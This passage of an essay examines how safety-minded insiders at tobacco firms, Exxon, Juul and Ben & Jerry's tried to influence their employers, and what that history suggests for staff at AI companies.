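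Jeffrey Wigand soon had doubts. Brenner (1996) reports in *The Man Who Knew Too Much* that he was unsettled to find no toxicologist or physicist on the staff. When he asked about research on nicotine's effects, colleagues told him the company didn't do that kind of work. Confidential files that later became public indicate that Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco, had done such research.

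In 1989 research heads from British American Tobacco's companies met to discuss, among other things, a less hazardous cigarette. Wigand says that Kendrick Wells, a Brown & Williamson lawyer, later cut those discussions from the minutes. Wells denied altering them. Givelber quotes an October 1989 memo in which Wells objected to a plan to approach regulators about modified cigarettes. Wells argued that science had not established that smoking caused disease, so no cigarette could be safer than another. The memo makes Wigand's account of the company's attitude easier to believe, though it does not show who changed the minutes.

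Wigand took his complaints to Thomas Sandefur, then the company's president. Wigand said Sandefur did not want to hear any more about a safer cigarette, because pursuing one would expose every other product to lawsuits. Lawyers for Sandefur and the company called this absolutely false. Wigand stayed at the company because he needed the salary and the health insurance, since one of his daughters required daily medical care. He told Focus 580 that he also thought he was changing things from inside.

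The final dispute was over coumarin, a sweet flavouring that causes liver tumours in mice. Brown & Williamson had taken it out of cigarettes but still used it in a pipe tobacco. After an independent report linked it to several cancers, Wigand asked the company to remove it at once. He says Sandefur refused because sales would suffer and told him to keep looking for a substitute.

Sandefur became chief executive and fired Wigand on 24 March 1993, citing poor performance and communication. Wigand's appraisals had been good for three years and bad in the fourth. In September 1993, Brown & Williamson sued him for discussing his severance package and stopped his severance payments and his family's health benefits. It restored the benefits after he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement.

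The agreement kept Wigand quiet only briefly. In 1994 he notified the company and talked to government investigators. He recorded the *60 Minutes* interview in August 1995, but CBS delayed the broadcast for fear of a lawsuit. In November he testified in Mississippi's case against the industry. Someone leaked the sealed deposition to the *Wall Street Journal*, which published it in January 1996, nine days before CBS broadcast the interview. In the deposition, Wigand accused Sandefur of lying to Congress about nicotine and the company's lawyers of concealing research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*.

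Brown & Williamson answered with a 500-page file on Wigand's character. The *Journal* checked it and found scanty or contradictory evidence for many of the serious charges. But Wigand was not a disinterested witness. CBS had paid him $12,000 as a consultant on another tobacco story and promised to cover his losses if Brown & Williamson sued. Years later, an anti-smoking foundation paid him $125,000 a year, according to the West Virginia Record's *'Insider' Wigand compensated generously as unpaid tobacco fact witness*.

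### Why a safer cigarette was a legal risk

When sick smokers sued, tobacco companies argued that nobody had proved cigarettes caused disease, and that smokers knew the risk and had chosen to take it. Selling a safer cigarette would have undermined the first argument by implying that the others were dangerous. A British American Tobacco letter in SourceWatch's *Reasons for not making a safer cigarette* warned a scientist of this. A smoker's lawyer could also have asked why the company had not sold the safer cigarette earlier.

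American law has a rule meant to prevent this problem. If a guest falls on a dark staircase and the owner installs a light the next day, the guest generally cannot use the light to prove that the owner was negligent. But if the owner disputes that a light was feasible, the guest may be able to use it to show that it was. Tobacco companies had long said that nobody could make a safer cigarette, so feasibility would come up in almost any case about design. R.J. Reynolds concluded from its own legal analysis that the rule gave it virtually no protection.

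Even doing research could put a tobacco company at legal risk. The scientist Ernest Wynder had produced tumours in mice by painting smoke residue on their skin, and the industry denied that this showed anything about people. In 1966 a lawyer for American Tobacco warned that if the company ran similar experiments, juries would take it as an admission that Wynder's experiments were meaningful.

Fear of lawsuits was probably only part of the explanation. British American Tobacco also denied in Britain that smoking caused disease, though far fewer people there would risk a lawsuit because the loser must pay the other side's costs. Companies also feared frightening their customers and coming under FDA regulation. R.J. Reynolds still developed Premier, a cigarette that heated tobacco instead of burning it, while its lawyers prepared arguments for why it could not have done so sooner. Givelber doubts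 that the lawyers' advice made cigarettes more dangerous overall, since nobody had found a safe way to burn tobacco that smokers were likely to enjoy.

In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in the case in which DeNoble had testified. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she found that the companies had suppressed research and deceived the public for over 50 years, but that the government had not proved that they deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes. The evidence that companies silenced their scientists is therefore stronger than the evidence that they held back a safer cigarette.

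### Whether openness about danger removes the risk

In one respect, safety-motivated staff at an AI company that already warns about its models are much better off than DeNoble was. Researchers there can publish an example of dangerous behaviour without contradicting their employer, whereas for two years DeNoble could not describe his rat experiments to colleagues in the same building.

Some people in the tobacco industry saw benefits in being more open. In 1980 a British American Tobacco paper proposed admitting that smoking probably harmed a small percentage of heavy smokers, because the company's denials had damaged its credibility. Usborne, in *BAT memo 'discussed revealing health risks'*, quotes a memo from the same year whose author expected that the company would then seem as socially responsible as the liquor industry. The chief scientist at R.J. Reynolds lobbied against the change,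 and British American Tobacco kept its position.

By 2005 Philip Morris was stating publicly that smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease, but it went on selling cigarettes. Quintana and Roa (2019) argue in *Tobacco industry now openly admits that it is aware that cigarettes are harmful* that companies made such admissions to promote e-cigarettes and similar products. The danger of cigarettes had become a reason to buy the new products. Openness therefore removed an obstacle to safer products, but it gave no one inside the company the power to withdraw cigarettes.

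A company's public warnings about AI may not remove the legal risk from its safety research. Negligence cases depend partly on what a company knew. A general warning that AI could be catastrophic is poor evidence that the company knew of a fault in a particular model, but an internal report of a serious fault, written a week before the model's release, is much better evidence. A cautious lawyer might still prefer that nobody write that report, even at a very candid company. Warnings can also help a company in court. Once Congress required them on cigarette packs, tobacco companies used them to argue that smokers had accepted the risk. An AI company might try this argument against its users, though it would hardly work against people who had never used the product.

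### What the two scientists changed

DeNoble and Wigand both made requests specific enough to check whether their employers met them, and the employers refused the most important ones. DeNoble wanted to publish the self-administration study. Wigand wanted Brown & Williamson to continue work on a safer cigarette and to remove coumarin from the pipe tobacco. The company eventually removed the coumarin, but it had been looking for a substitute before he arrived, so his objections may have made no difference.

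The companies granted what was easy for them to give. Philip Morris paid for DeNoble's laboratory and promoted him in August 1983, a few weeks after making him withdraw his paper. Budgets and promotions would have badly misled anyone who used them to judge the company's commitment. Neither man is known to have changed a major decision while he worked there. DeNoble could not have gained much by threatening to resign, since the company closed the laboratory itself.

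Hardly anyone outside Philip Morris could have checked DeNoble's work, because his reports went only to directors and more senior managers. The public did not know he worked there, so he did little to make the company look responsible. Critics who say that well-meaning insiders did this for tobacco companies have a better example in the outside scientists who took the industry's grants. Managers did, however, ask DeNoble to review public health reports as an outsider would, leaving out what he knew from the laboratory, so that they would have a response ready.

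Both men had more influence after they left. PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* calls Wigand's deposition the most important evidence from inside the industry in the states' lawsuits, which led to the 1998 settlement. He had help from a paralegal, Merrell Williams, who had taken thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's files from a law office, and from scientists who had written about the files in a medical journal before Wigand's interview went on air. Wigand told Focus 580 that in those files he finally saw the research he had asked for as head of the department. Investigators also wanted to hear from him and DeNoble, whereas a former employee with a similar story in 1984 might have found nobody to tell.

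Unlike staff at a mission-founded company, DeNoble and Wigand joined firms with an established product and no founding promise to invoke. The closest equivalent was the 1954 advertisement. Neither DeNoble in his testimony nor Wigand in his *60 Minutes* interview mentioned anyone quoting it to managers. Doing so would probably have achieved little, because the managers had not joined because of that promise. DeNoble usually worked with three or four people, in a psychology group of about a dozen. In his testimony, he did not mention anyone else at Philip Morris protesting when the laboratory closed.

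## Exxon's climate research while the harm lay in the future

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told its top managers that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was probably warming the planet. The damage was still a forecast, and no government yet limited carbon dioxide to protect the climate. Exxon's scientists could therefore warn the company before the worst harm happened and before the rules were written, which are two of the advantages that supposedly set AI staff apart from reformers in older industries.

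### Black's warning

Black (1978) wrote *The Greenhouse Effect*, an updated version of the talk, for colleagues who had missed the original. The best climate model then available predicted that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm most of the earth by 2 to 3°C, and the poles by two or three times as much. The change in rainfall would benefit some countries, while others could lose their farming.

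Black openly acknowledged that the models left out important processes and that some biologists thought clearing forests had released as much carbon dioxide as burning fuel. But he also warned that better knowledge might make the predictions more severe. Scientists thought there were five to ten years left before "hard decisions regarding changes in energy strategies might become critical". In his summary, Black described the research that would settle the open questions but did not ask Exxon to sell less oil. Exxon soon decided to do some of that research.

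### What Exxon wanted from the research

In March 1978, Harold Weinberg, a research manager at Exxon, suggested that the company start a worldwide programme on carbon dioxide. He thought it might be the chance to use its talents for something "aimed at benefitting mankind", according to InsideClimate News' *Exxon's Own Research Confirmed Fossil Fuels' Role in Global Warming Decades Ago*. Other managers decided the job was too big for one company.

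Henry Shaw, who led the smaller programme that Exxon approved, gave more businesslike reasons in a letter to research executives that December. He wrote that Exxon needed to know how the greenhouse effect might affect its business. It also needed scientists whom the government and its own managers respected, so that they could "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". Eleven months later, Shaw called for "a very aggressive defensive program" of research because he thought legislation affecting the company had a good chance of passing. Both documents appear in InsideClimate News' *Exxon Believed Deep Dive Into Climate Research Would Protect Its Business*.

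The chemical engineer Edward Garvey joined Exxon in 1978 to work for Shaw. Garvey (2019), in *Written Statement to the Congressional Oversight Committee*, recalled hearing that the research would earn the company a "place at the table" when scientists and policymakers discussed the climate. He attached slides that he, Shaw and two Columbia University scientists had prepared for a government official in 1979. The slides listed some of the same reasons for the research, along with its public relations value and the improvement it would bring to Exxon's image.

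These motives were self-interested, but they gave the scientists a good deal of freedom, since biased research would not have made Exxon credible. The Columbia scientists insisted on publishing whatever they found, and Exxon agreed. Victor DeNoble had no such freedom at Philip Morris. But the arrangement was weak because the research was most useful to Exxon while its managers expected legislation.

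### The tanker and the wine

Nobody knew how quickly the oceans absorbed carbon dioxide. If they took up a lot, the world would have more time before it had to give up fossil fuels. The rate at which the gas moves between air and sea depends on two quantities:

flow = transfer coefficient × driving force

The driving force is the difference between the pressure of carbon dioxide in the air and in the surface water. The transfer coefficient measures how easily the gas crosses the surface, which varies with wind and waves. In August 1979 Exxon fitted instruments to the supertanker *Esso Atlantic* to measure the driving force on its regular trips between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. Shaw's group planned to measure the transfer coefficient from drilling ships.

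Exxon's researchers also wanted to test about 100 bottles of old French wine. Plants take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, from the air, but fossil fuels have been underground so long that their carbon-14 has decayed. The more fossil carbon there was in the air when the grapes grew, the less carbon-14 the wine should contain. The tests would have helped show how much of the extra carbon dioxide came from fuel and how much from cleared forests.

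Garvey put spending on the tanker at more than $900,000 a year at its peak, but InsideClimate News reports a budget of just over $1 million for three years. Either sum was a small fraction of the more than $600 million Exxon spent each year on research and development. The company cancelled the tanker project in 1982, before the team had finished processing its data, and also dropped the wine study. Garvey's team had published one paper, about the equipment. The Columbia scientists later used the measurements in their work on the carbon cycle.

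### The modelling work

Exxon had meanwhile begun to build computer models of the climate. It hired the astronomer Brian Flannery from Harvard and the mathematician Andrew Callegari from New York University. Callegari brought in a former colleague, Martin Hoffert, as a consultant.

One Exxon project tested a theory from Reginald Newell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He had argued that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the earth by less than about 1°C, because extra heat at the equator would mostly evaporate water rather than raise temperatures. Exxon's team found that evaporation did limit warming in the tropics, but greater warming at the poles offset this and left the global average within the 1.5 to 4.5°C range most scientists expected.

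The team's manager, Roger Cohen, also objected when a colleague wrote in 1981 that the early effects would be "well short of catastrophic". He replied that the climate takes decades to respond, so the effects could look modest in 2030 while much worse ones were already on their way. He thought it "distinctly possible" that the later warming would be catastrophic for a substantial part of the world's population, as InsideClimate News' *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models* recounts.

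In September 1982 Cohen asked Exxon to let the team publish. He admitted that reporters might connect the research to the company's main business, but argued that withholding the results would breach Exxon's "ethical credo on honesty and integrity". Exxon agreed, and the scientists published at least three papers in 1983 and 1984. This is the clearest case of Exxon granting a specific request from its climate scientists. It also suggests that staff can appeal to a company's stated values even when it has no founding mission. But the results agreed with what outside scientists were already saying, so Exxon gave up little by publishing them.

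The research had much less effect on what Exxon planned to sell. The company expected to make synthetic fuels from coal and shale, which release more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil. In a draft position paper, Exxon (1981) saw no reason to hold back the synthetic fuel industry, since its growth would make carbon dioxide double only five years sooner. In November 1982 an environmental manager sent executives a primer acknowledging that preventing the warming "would require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion". It also called large changes in energy use premature, and its cover letter told readers not to distribute it outside the company.

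In the 1980s, Exxon worried about developing a huge Indonesian gas field that would release a lot of carbon dioxide. Its scientists may have contributed to that worry, but fear of future regulation would explain it equally well.

### Why Exxon cut the budget

The cuts began with a planning study in January 1981. Long, a research manager who circulated it, recommended that Exxon continue its existing projects but not plan a larger programme (Long, 1981). More research would need scarce skills and more of Exxon's own money, because the government was unlikely to help pay. The study also noted that there was "no near term threat of legislation to control CO2", according to InsideClimate News' *Exxon Made Deep Cuts in Climate Research Budget in the 1980s*.

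In June 1982 a memo from A. M. Natkin to Weinberg cut that year's carbon dioxide research budget from $900,000 to $385,000, and the next year's to $150,000. Natkin thought this would be enough to keep some expertise in the company, follow new discoveries and answer inquiries. Garvey said Exxon cancelled the tanker project because the oil market had collapsed. A further fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s led Exxon to lay off more staff, including many who worked on climate. Exxon's scientists published no peer-reviewed climate research from 1986 to 1990.

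### The turn to public doubt

The threat of legislation returned in the hot summer of 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that global warming had begun. That August, Joseph Carlson, a public affairs manager, drafted a company position that acknowledged the role of fossil fuels but advised Exxon to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science, according to Climate Files' *1988 Exxon Memo on the Greenhouse Effect*. Frank Sprow, the head of corporate research, wrote that any further greenhouse research should protect the value of Exxon's oil, gas and coal and preserve its business options. He later said the company adopted this as policy, New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported.

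Duane LeVine, a senior science manager at Exxon, briefed the company's directors on climate change in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *How Exxon went from leader to skeptic on climate change research* reports that he told them scientists generally expected 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming by the middle of the 21st century, with mostly bad consequences. He also warned that demands for immediate action could lead to "irreversible and costly Draconian steps", and proposed telling the public that more research should come first. Flannery similarly wrote in a company newsletter that efforts to prevent climate change would affect Exxon sooner than climate change itself.

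Exxon then spent years telling the public that the science was too uncertain to act on, much as the tobacco companies had done about smoking and cancer. It was also a leading member of the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that fought limits on emissions. In 1997 Exxon's chairman, Lee Raymond, mocked climate models in a speech against the Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to cut emissions.

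Two of the scientists who had confirmed the consensus later questioned it. Flannery survived the layoffs, became the company's chief scientist and was a prominent sceptic by the early 1990s. Cohen still found the case for human-caused warming "very tight" while he worked at Exxon, but in 2008 he called it "flimsy". It is hard to know what changed their minds. Cohen's account does not suggest that he was hiding his opinion to keep his job, and Flannery may also have believed what he said. Even so, Flannery's career is a worrying example for anyone who hopes that scientists will restrain a company from inside. He was one of Exxon's best-informed scientists, and he stayed for decades and ended up helping to make the case against action.

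### How accurate the forecasts were

Exxon's later claims about uncertainty would be easier to defend if its own forecasts had been poor. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared those forecasts with the warming that followed. The study covered 32 internal documents and 72 papers by scientists at Exxon or at ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999. Twelve of these documents and papers, dated 1977 to 2003, contained forecasts of temperature over time that could be scored. They included 16 projections. Twelve projections came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, usually with outside colleagues, and the other four came from published work that the scientists had passed on to managers.

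The simpler of two tests compared the predicted warming per decade with the observed warming. This can penalise a good climate model for a bad guess about how much fuel people would burn. The other test therefore compared warming with the change in radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. It used this formula:

implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

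Forcing is measured in watts per square metre, and doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7. Dividing the temperature rise by the rise in forcing and multiplying by 3.7 therefore gives roughly the warming that a doubling would bring. For example, if the temperature rose by 0.8°C while forcing rose by 1.6, the implied response would be 1.85°C. Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if its difference from the observations was small enough to be statistical noise, using a 95% confidence interval.

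| How they counted | Accurate on warming over time | Accurate after allowing for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 16 projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| Each of the 12 graphs or tables | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, with an uncertainty of 0.04°C, compared with an average of 0.19°C for 18 academic and government models. Supran and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is perfect and zero is no better than predicting no change. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, and the outside models averaged 69%.

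The projection that Black showed managers in 1977 overestimated the warming and scored worst on both tests. Managers could not have known then which forecasts would turn out to be accurate, so the later accuracy does not by itself prove that anybody ignored a certainty. But the scientists' stated margin of error was close to that of outside researchers and never included the possibility of no human-caused warming. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, so their interpretation deserves a close look, though readers can check the scores against the published forecasts.

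The study also makes the comparison with tobacco less exact. Exxon knew about as much as academic scientists did, and much of what it knew was in journals, so a leak of its scientists' findings would not have surprised the world the way DeNoble's findings did in 1994. Outsiders did not know that Exxon's own experts agreed with them.

### ExxonMobil's reply and the 2019 ruling

ExxonMobil says its scientists' conclusions were always within the mainstream of their day and that it has continued its climate research, publishing more than 50 peer-reviewed papers. In a lawsuit brought by Massachusetts, the company quoted caveats from its old documents, including one about "major uncertainties" in how soon carbon dioxide would double and how much warming would result. An article on the economics website Econlib argues that reporters found no "smoking gun", only papers by employees who believed different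 things at different times.

These replies are partly right. Black's talk was full of caveats, and LeVine may have sincerely believed that governments were moving too fast. But good research does not answer the complaint about the company's advertisements and speeches. If anything, the 50 papers show that a company can benefit from its scientists' reputation long after they have lost influence over it. In 1979 an Energy Department official praised Exxon's research as a model for other companies, and ExxonMobil was still pointing to its research record in 2015, although it had long since stopped following the early scientists' conclusions.

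ExxonMobil also won a securities fraud case brought by New York's attorney general, who had accused it of misleading investors in the 2010s by telling them that it planned for one future cost of carbon regulation while using lower figures internally. In December 2019 Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had not proved any material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. He stressed that this was a securities fraud case, not a climate change case, and that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for its emissions. He was not asked to decide what Exxon's scientists knew in 1980 or whether the company had misled the general public.

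### Why being early was not enough

AI companies are not the first to face harm that is still in the future. Because the harm from climate change had yet to arrive, Exxon gave its scientists a hearing, a budget and permission to publish, but little control over the business. Several things limited their influence.

Exxon (1980) forecast that carbon dioxide would double by about 2060, though some scientists thought it could happen by 2035. No executive at Black's briefing could expect to still be running the company in 2060. Black's deadline of five to ten years was much closer, but it was for making decisions, and a manager could miss it without anything visibly going wrong.

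Falling oil prices made the research easy to cut, but the savings were too small for prices to be the whole explanation. The managers had also stopped expecting legislation soon, which removed much of the reason to fund the research. When legislation became likely in 1988, they chose to fight it. The research had been most useful to Exxon when regulation seemed probable but not imminent.

The scientists also had no outside body to report to that could make Exxon act. Although Shaw sat on government committees, and Exxon's head of research told a conference in 1982 that the world had begun to move away from fossil fuels, the officials who admired the work could not require the company to continue it, let alone change its investments.

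The largest obstacle was the product, because burning oil always releases carbon dioxide. Lead was an easier problem, since a refinery can take it out of petrol and still sell the petrol. Acting on the climate research would eventually have meant selling much less of the oil that made Exxon rich. The company had looked into solar power and other alternatives, but none could have replaced its oil business cheaply.

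### Which of these hold for AI companies

The clearest difference is that Exxon's scientists warned of a distant harm, while many safety-motivated staff at AI companies expect the gravest dangers within years, leaving aside the harm that AI already does. *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, has the date in its title, and Dario Amodei argues over whether the world can gain one or two extra years. Managers who ignore a warning may therefore still be in charge when the harm occurs, which should give staff more leverage than Exxon's scientists had. But short timelines also make delay riskier for a company, because a rival could pull ahead at the most important time. Flannery's point about regulation also applies, since a company may fear strict rules more than a catastrophe if the rules are likely to come first.

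Commercial incentives are a weaker difference between AI companies and Exxon. Some safety research helps an AI company sell its models, since customers want them to behave reliably, whereas Exxon's tanker measurements in the Atlantic did not help it sell petrol. An AI company would probably keep funding that kind of safety research through a bad year. Research on dangers that only future models might pose looks more like the tanker project, and a company short of cash or computing power could postpone it just as easily.

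For AI, the United States still mostly lacks an outside authority, since federal testing was voluntary in mid-2026. Unlike Exxon's scientists, an AI company employee with an alarming result may also have no independent expert who can confirm it. Academic researchers could study the climate for themselves, but they often cannot examine an unreleased model unless the company lets them.

Whether AI companies can change their product cheaply depends on where the danger comes from. If a model deceives its users because of a flaw in its training, the company may be able to fix the flaw and sell a better model. But if the danger comes from the model's ability to do almost any job without supervision, removing that ability would take away what customers are paying for. Staff who asked for this would be in much the same position as a scientist asking Exxon to sell less oil. A request to delay a model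 is easier to grant, because the company can still sell it six months later.

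## Founding missions at Juul and Ben & Jerry's

Staff at Juul Labs and Ben & Jerry's could accuse their employers of betraying a founding mission, unlike DeNoble, Wigand and Exxon's climate scientists, whose employers never had one. Juul's founders said they wanted to replace the cigarette, and Ben & Jerry's founders wanted their ice cream business to do some good as well as make money. Each firm later sold itself, wholly or in part, to a much larger company with other priorities.

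### The Stanford project that became Juul

Adam Bowen and James Monsees were studying product design at Stanford when they decided to do something about their own smoking, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. In their thesis presentation, they discussed design for social change and asked whether it was "possible to make a safe cigarette", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Juul founders aimed for big tech glory and got Big Tobacco, instead* (2019). Wigand had pursued the same idea at Brown & Williamson without success, but Bowen and Monsees could pursue it at their own company, which had no cigarette business to protect.

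They also had a less medical ambition. The Stanford Daily's *Juul founders call e-cigarette prototype “a luxury good” in 2005 thesis footage* (2019) quotes them as hoping to "take tobacco back to being a luxury good". Juul itself released the footage on a web page about its mission of helping adults stop smoking cigarettes. The two aims do not fit together well, because a luxury good might appeal to anybody, including people who don't smoke and would have no interest in a device that only helps people quit.

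The pair started their first company, Ploom, in 2007. Vice's *JUUL Founders’ First Marketing Boss* describes how they recruited Kurt Sonderegger, who had spent most of a decade at Red Bull. They told him they were starting a tech company, and they planned to make a technologically advanced alternative to smoking. That aim was there from the beginning, but so was the attraction of a start-up. It is even harder to say why people joined later, when Juul was growing so fast that its shares could make an employee rich.

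### How teenagers took up Juul

The Juul went on sale in 2015. It looked like a USB drive and turned nicotine liquid from a disposable pod into vapour. Robert Jackler, a Stanford professor who studies tobacco advertising, told Congress in *The Role of the Company in the JUUL Teen Epidemic* (2019) that the launch advertisements closely copied those for traditional cigarettes and exploited youth culture, for example with an image resembling the singer Ariana Grande. Animated versions of the advertisements ran on billboards in Times Square.

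Bowen said in 2019 that the campaign had lasted less than six months and had no effect on sales. Jackler compared this with Monsees's boast in February 2016, when Juul was seven months old, that theirs was the fastest-growing e-cigarette company in the world. The remarks don't quite contradict each other, since a new product can grow quickly from almost nothing regardless of its advertising.

Juul became popular with teenagers. E-cigarette use among American high school students more than doubled between 2017 and 2019, according to the Prevent Cancer Foundation's *In a setback for youth prevention, FDA authorizes Juul*. Juul's launch campaign was over by then, so the device itself, its flavours and imitation among friends probably explain much of the rise.

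Juul earned the same amount from a pod whether the buyer was a 45-year-old smoker or a 16-year-old who had never smoked. Staff therefore could not tell from sales figures whether the mission was succeeding. They needed to know how many customers had given up cigarettes and how many had never smoked them.

### Altria's money

In December 2018 Altria, the owner of Philip Morris USA, bought 35% of Juul for about $12.8 billion. The deal valued Juul at more than $36 billion. The Los Angeles Times had put its value at $15 billion the month before. Juul distributed $2 billion among roughly 1,500 employees, an average of about $1.3 million each.

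Some staff were angry at the prospect of working with a cigarette company, according to press reports at the time. Juul's chief executive, Kevin Burns, said Juul had been sceptical too but had come to believe the partnership would help more smokers switch. This belief had some basis, because Altria offered Juul space in shops beside its own cigarettes and a way to reach the adults who bought them. But Juul wanted to make cigarettes obsolete, and it sold a third of itself to the country's biggest cigarette seller despite the staff's objections.

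The payouts gave employees a strong reason to accept the sale. They also made it easier for unhappy employees to leave afterwards, but by then the sale was final. Burns left in September 2019, and an Altria executive, K.C. Crosthwaite, replaced him. The deal went badly for Altria, which in 2023 exchanged its shares, which it then valued at about $250 million, for rights to some of Juul's technology.

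### The settlements and the regulator

Juul stopped selling its mango, mint and creme pods in 2019. Those flavours had brought in most of its sales and were popular with teenagers, according to *Juul gets OK to sell updated vaping device with age-gating technology* (Perrone, 2026). Dropping them was a sacrifice, but the government had announced in September that it planned to clear most flavoured e-cigarettes from the market, so a company that cared nothing about teenagers might have done the same.

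Juul has paid roughly $3 billion to settle government and private lawsuits over teenage use and laid off hundreds of employees. The settlements include a 2022 agreement for $438.5 million with 33 states and Puerto Rico, and a 2023 agreement for $462 million with six more states and the District of Columbia.

The Food and Drug Administration banned Juul's products in June 2022 but suspended the ban a month later, after the company appealed. Reuters' *US FDA approves Juul's tobacco and menthol e-cigarettes* (2025) reported that Juul had come close to filing for bankruptcy. In July 2025 the agency authorised the original device with tobacco and menthol pods. In its latest decision on Juul, on 28 August 2026, it authorised JUUL2, a new version that owners can set to require an age check before it unlocks.

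American law requires the FDA to consider the whole population, so the benefit to smokers who switch must outweigh the risk to everyone else, including teenagers. Authorisation does not mean that a product is safe, and the FDA said in 2025 that no tobacco product is safe.

### Harm reduction or a new addiction

Juul's defenders can point to evidence from the FDA, which reported that 19.9% to 34.6% of smokers who used tobacco-flavoured JUUL2 pods had stopped smoking cigarettes entirely after six weeks, as had 28.4% to 49.3% of those who used menthol pods. Six weeks is a short time, and smokers often relapse, but Juul had also submitted a two-year study of adults to get its original device authorised, and that study found high rates of complete switching. Juul Labs (2025) says that more than two million Americans have used its products to give up cigarettes altogether.

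Juul's critics focus on teenagers. In July 2025 a letter released by Senator Durbin's office (2025) blamed Juul for addicting millions of children to nicotine, many of whom would never have picked up a cigarette. After the FDA authorised JUUL2, *Krishnamoorthi Blasts FDA Decision to Authorize New JUUL2 Vaping Products* (2026), from the congressman's office, stressed that the agency had acknowledged that menthol might appeal to young people. Menthol was also the flavour with which more smokers switched from cigarettes.

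Both accounts could be right. Philip Morris had hoped that DeNoble would find a substitute as rewarding as nicotine but less harmful, and Juul sold something close to that. A device has to satisfy smokers to replace cigarettes, but the nicotine that satisfies them can also addict someone who has never smoked. The recent authorisations are good evidence in favour of the products now on sale, which have no fruit flavours and are sold at a time when fewer teenagers vape, but they do not show whether Juul did more good than harm between 2015 and 2019.

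Juul's stated mission concerned only people who already smoked, so the company could have helped every adult customer switch from cigarettes and still have done harm overall. The mission included no promise about teenagers that an employee could have quoted when objecting to the launch advertisements.

### The board that Unilever accepted

Juul's founders never gave an outside body the power to enforce their mission, but Ben & Jerry's had such a body for a quarter of a century. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978, paid what they considered liveable wages and opposed the use of growth hormones in cows. By 1999 the company's shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the conglomerate Unilever bought it.

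To win the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board that served as a mission guardian, a body with the legal power to put a company's stated purpose ahead of its investors' wishes. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats. The other nine directors chose their own colleagues and successors, and Unilever could not dismiss them. Two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), describe the board in detail in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

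These independent directors had the main responsibility for the social mission and for what the contracts called the essential integrity of the brand. They could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever was responsible for everything else, including finance, operations and the quality of the ice cream. It also appointed the chief executive, to whom all staff ultimately reported.

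Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors kept their quarrels private for about twenty years. According to the directors' own lawsuit, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. If that account is accurate, it is a clear case of a mission's guardians changing a costly decision.

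### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, including in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements there. Israeli law made this difficult because it forbids companies from refusing customers because of where they live. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

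The announcement also said that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The Unilever-appointed chief executive added that sentence without the directors' agreement, and the directors had to tell NBC that it did not reflect their position.

Senators and pro-Israel groups attacked Unilever, and at least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. Its chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022. It is hard to say how much of this the Ben & Jerry's announcement caused, because Unilever had published disappointing results in the same weeks, and Jope had also angered investors with a failed attempt to buy a consumer health business.

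In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to end. The settlement gave him ownership of the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the West Bank, with the right to sell the ice cream there permanently under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

### How the directors lost their seats

The independent directors sued, and that December Unilever settled. It promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay a total of $5 million to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. Unilever rejected the first groups she chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, and they later accused Unilever of removing Ben & Jerry's chief executive, who had supported the company's activism. Unilever said he had resigned voluntarily.

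Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new firm, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, in December 2025. At the same time, Magnum imposed a nine-year limit on directors' terms that counted years already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, and by January 2026 six of the eight board members had gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The former directors say this breached the 2000 agreement. According to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026), they also complain that Magnum changed the rules so that the board could meet without any independent members.

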